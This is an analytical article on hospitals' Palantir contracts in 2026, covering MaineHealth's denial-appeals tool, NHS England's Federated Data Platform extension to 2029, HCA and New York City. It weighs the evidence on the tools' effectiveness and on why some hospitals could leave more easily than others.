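In a statement on July 22, 2026, MaineHealth (2026) said that the tool identifies patterns in denials and compares them with the insurers' own policies. Here is how that could work, with invented details:

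1. An insurer refuses 40 back scans in a month, each time because the patient hasn't first tried six weeks of physical therapy.
2. The software groups the 40 refusals together, since they give the same reason.
3. It compares that reason with the insurer's written policy, which drops the therapy requirement for patients with weakness in a leg.
4. Staff check the 40 patients' notes, perhaps with the software's help, and find 15 with leg weakness.
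5. MaineHealth appeals those 15 refusals by citing the insurer's own rule.

The benefit to patients depends on when the denial comes. Some insurers require approval before a scan or operation, and overturning a refusal at that stage can get the patient treated sooner. If the insurer refuses to pay afterward, a successful appeal mainly helps the hospital's finances, though it may also save the patient from a bill.

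MaineHealth said that the tool had helped overturn denials for "thousands" of patients. This is plausible but is weak evidence that the software works, because insurers reversed about 2.7 million denials (91% of 3 million) in a single year. The union dates the contract to 2025 or earlier, so many of those reversals may have come before MaineHealth had the tool. To show that the tool works, MaineHealth would need to publish the share of denials overturned, or the average wait for an answer, before and after it started using it.

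Other hospitals use Palantir for similar work. According to the factsheet by Popular Democracy and AFSC, Nebraska Medicine signed a multiyear contract in 2024 that includes responding to denials, and Palantir has a product called AIP for Denials Management.

### What the nurses asked for, and what MaineHealth told them

By May 2026, nurses at Maine Medical Center had asked MaineHealth about the contract and about its use of patients' information. Janel Crowley, a nurse on the board of the Maine State Nurses Association, said managers had "refused to share any information with us," according to the Bangor Daily News. She called it a "secret contract." The contract's terms were secret, but its existence was public because in September 2025 Palantir had posted a video titled "Defending Maine's Medical Safety Net," which the factsheet cites.

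MaineHealth answered with a letter on July 13. National Nurses United called it the "latest refusal" to address the nurses' concerns and be open about the contract. That description comes only from the union, so MaineHealth may have explained more than the union reported.

Nine days later, on the eve of a rally, MaineHealth published the statement about denials. The protesters had therefore obtained some information, but the contract had not ended. In August, the union still complained that MaineHealth would not disclose how extensively it cooperated with Palantir. The table compares the main questions with MaineHealth's July statement.

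| Question | MaineHealth's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Contesting insurers' denials, and nothing else |
| Does it affect clinical decisions? | No |
| Who controls patients' data? | MaineHealth, under federal privacy law |
| How well does it work? | It has helped "thousands" of patients |
| How much does it cost? | No answer |
| When does the contract end? | No answer |
| Can Palantir's staff see patients' records? | No answer |
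| May Palantir de-identify records and reuse them? | No answer |

MaineHealth has a good answer to nurses who think the tool sets staffing levels or chooses treatments, but it has been less clear about data sharing. It said it doesn't share data "outside of MaineHealth's oversight," which could still allow Palantir's employees to work with patients' records under MaineHealth's supervision.

The statement also covers only what the tool does now. A contract can allow a hospital to add other uses later, as Tampa General did. MaineHealth could show what its contract allows by publishing it with the price blacked out. Records laws required New York's public hospitals to release theirs, but those laws generally don't cover private nonprofits like MaineHealth.

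### England's £330 million platform

In November 2023, NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, chose a group of companies led by Palantir to provide its Federated Data Platform. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. Each hospital trust gets its own version of the platform to connect its records, schedule operations and manage discharges.

NHS England committed to only the first three years of the contract, to March 2027. According to its *Contract explainer*, it could then extend the contract by two years, then twice by one year, to March 2031. The option not to extend in 2027 became known as the break clause.

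Use of the NHS Federated Data Platform has grown quickly. In March 2025, 72 trusts were live, according to *NHS*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Smyth, 2025). By the end of May 2026, 139 were live and 170 had signed up, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits*. If England has 215 trusts, the number in the American factsheet, about 65% were live, which was still short of the government's aim. In *NHS Trusts*, another ministerial answer, Merron (2026) said the program was on track to support adoption by 85% of trusts by March 2026.

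A trust described as "live" may make little use of the platform. The *Guardian* found that 29 trusts listed as benefiting from it said they didn't use it. The contract also pays for trusts' access, so a trust can sign up without spending much of its own money on the software.

### Has it helped English patients?

NHS England publishes results for individual tools. The table gives its figures up to the end of March 2026.

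| Tool | Trusts reporting benefits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling operations | 39 | 111,589 more patients had procedures than in an earlier period |
| Checking waiting lists for treatment | 27 | 993,477 people taken off the lists |
| Planning discharges | 25 | 13.6% fewer days of delay for patients who stayed more than a week |
| Tracking cancer patients | 2 | 6.8% average improvement against a 28-day target for diagnosis |

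NHS England said in the same release that 137 trusts were reporting benefits, but no tool in the table accounts for more than 39 of them. The 137 also include trusts that use the platform for data analysis and office work.

The discharge figure is the most useful because it compares the 12 months before and after each trust introduced the tool. A fall of 13.6% would free many beds. But NHS England doesn't compare these trusts with similar ones that lacked the tool, so other efforts to speed up discharges could explain some of the fall. The waiting-list figure is the least useful because it includes people who had already been treated, moved abroad or paid for private care. Removing them makes the list more accurate but doesn't increase the number of patients treated.

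Ministers have sometimes overstated how well established the results are. In one answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a minister said the platform had supported nearly 94,000 people with cancer, "with 7% seeing a reduction" in the time to diagnosis. NHS England's figure is an average improvement against a target, based on two trusts, while the 94,000 people came from five. The minister was more careful about the extra operations, attributing them only "partly" to better use of operating rooms.

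Hegarty (2026) writes in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* that NHS England has admitted it can't show "cause and effect." Hegarty works for the campaign group Foxglove, whose own figures on English hospitals don't show it either. NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation led by Imperial College London, but the final report isn't due until 2029.

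### Why the government kept Palantir until 2029

Opposition in England went beyond street protests. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's library, reports that medical unions and members of Parliament wanted the contract to end, and that two parliamentary committees recommended against extending it. The headline of TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'* suggests that some staff also disliked the software.

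*Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that James Frith, a health minister, told members of Parliament that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of sharing their data, with about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. That is only about one in a thousand people in England. But Frith's statement is good evidence that a supplier's reputation can affect a health service, since his government was responsible for the contract and had no reason to exaggerate.

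By March 2026, ministers were reportedly considering the break clause. Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, said using it would "harm patient care," according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). A government review later found that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*.

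Hegarty called this "nonsense," because the contract requires Palantir to keep the service running for up to 24 months after it ends. Foxglove seems to be right about this. The government could have ended the contract in March 2027 and replaced the platform during those two years. Hospitals might have noticed little difference at first, but Palantir would have had a definite end date and less chance to expand.

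On November 16, Frith announced the two-year extension and called it "a bridge, not the destination." The search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Frith said that the NHS must avoid depending too much on one technology, but he didn't say whether Palantir could bid again. Palantir welcomed the decision as "good news for patients and for the NHS."

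The extension runs to March 2029, so an 18-month process would have to begin by September 2027 to finish in time. After that, a new supplier would still need months or years to move more than a hundred trusts to its own system. The government could easily end up using one of the remaining one-year extensions, or the 24 months of help that Foxglove originally wanted it to rely on. The Imperial evaluation may also come too late to influence the choice.

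Hegarty (2026) claims in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers would have "rubber-stamped" the contract months earlier without the campaign. The campaign probably helped win the promise of a new competition. But the contract could not have run past March 2031, so the promised ending is at most two years early, and ministers could still change their minds.

### American hospitals since August 27

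By early December 2026, no US hospital system seems to have announced that it was ending a Palantir contract because of the August protests. New York had made its decision five months before the protests.

HCA hasn't publicly changed its position. In October it was still defending Timpani by saying nursing leaders make the final decisions, according to Bot Mutiny. The nurses who planned the December protest in Tampa were still demanding that HCA end its Palantir contracts, WGCU reported.

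MaineHealth doesn't seem to have changed its position since July either. It said then that it was "continuously evaluating the available products," so it could switch suppliers later and present the change as an ordinary business decision.

Three months is a short time to judge the campaign. Large organizations often wait for a contract to expire, and a private hospital can let one lapse without announcing it. The lack of announcements is good evidence that the protests had no quick effect, but weak evidence of what hospitals will do at their next renewal.

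### Why New York could leave more easily

The four customers differ in several ways that affect how easily they could leave.

| | New York City | MaineHealth | England's NHS | HCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Public | Private nonprofit | Public | Private, for profit |
| Can the public see the contract? | Yes, after a records request | No | Yes, a published version | No |
| Next known end date | October 2026 | Not public | March 2029 | Not public |
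| Main use | Finding missed charges | Contesting denials | Many uses at 139 trusts | Scheduling nurses at 80 to 130 hospitals |
| Decision | Don't renew | Keep | Extend, then seek a new supplier | Keep |

Public ownership helped campaigners in New York and England because they could read the contracts and question the people in charge at public hearings. Katz had to explain himself to the city council, and Frith to Parliament. It is harder to call MaineHealth's or HCA's executives to a hearing.

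Public ownership can't be the whole explanation, since England's health service is also public and kept Palantir. How much the hospitals relied on the software probably mattered more. New York's staff could take over one billing task, while the NHS would have to replace tools that hospitals use every day for operations and discharges. English ministers gave this difficulty as their reason for keeping Palantir. Even if they exaggerated it, replacing the software would be harder for the NHS than it was for New York.

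An approaching end date also lets a hospital leave without admitting a mistake. Katz was able to praise the software's record in the same answer in which he said it would be dropped. Opponents of MaineHealth's contract don't know when it ends, so they have a practical reason to keep asking about its length. Cleveland Clinic's 10-year agreement dates from around the start of 2023, so unless it allows an earlier exit, the clinic may have no easy opportunity to leave until about 2033.

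MaineHealth's tool may be easier to replace than the English platform, as the Portland nurse Meg Sinclair suggested, but the changeover could still cause trouble. At 250,000 denials a month, a three-month gap between tools would leave MaineHealth to handle 750,000 denials without the software, although it may use the tool for only some of them. Running the old and new tools together temporarily would avoid most of this problem, but MaineHealth would have to pay for both.

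Four cases are too few to separate these influences. No hospital has publicly dropped a Palantir tool over the complaint nurses make most often about hospital software, that it leaves their shifts short-staffed. New York's contract was for billing, and its opponents objected mainly to Palantir's work for ICE and the military.
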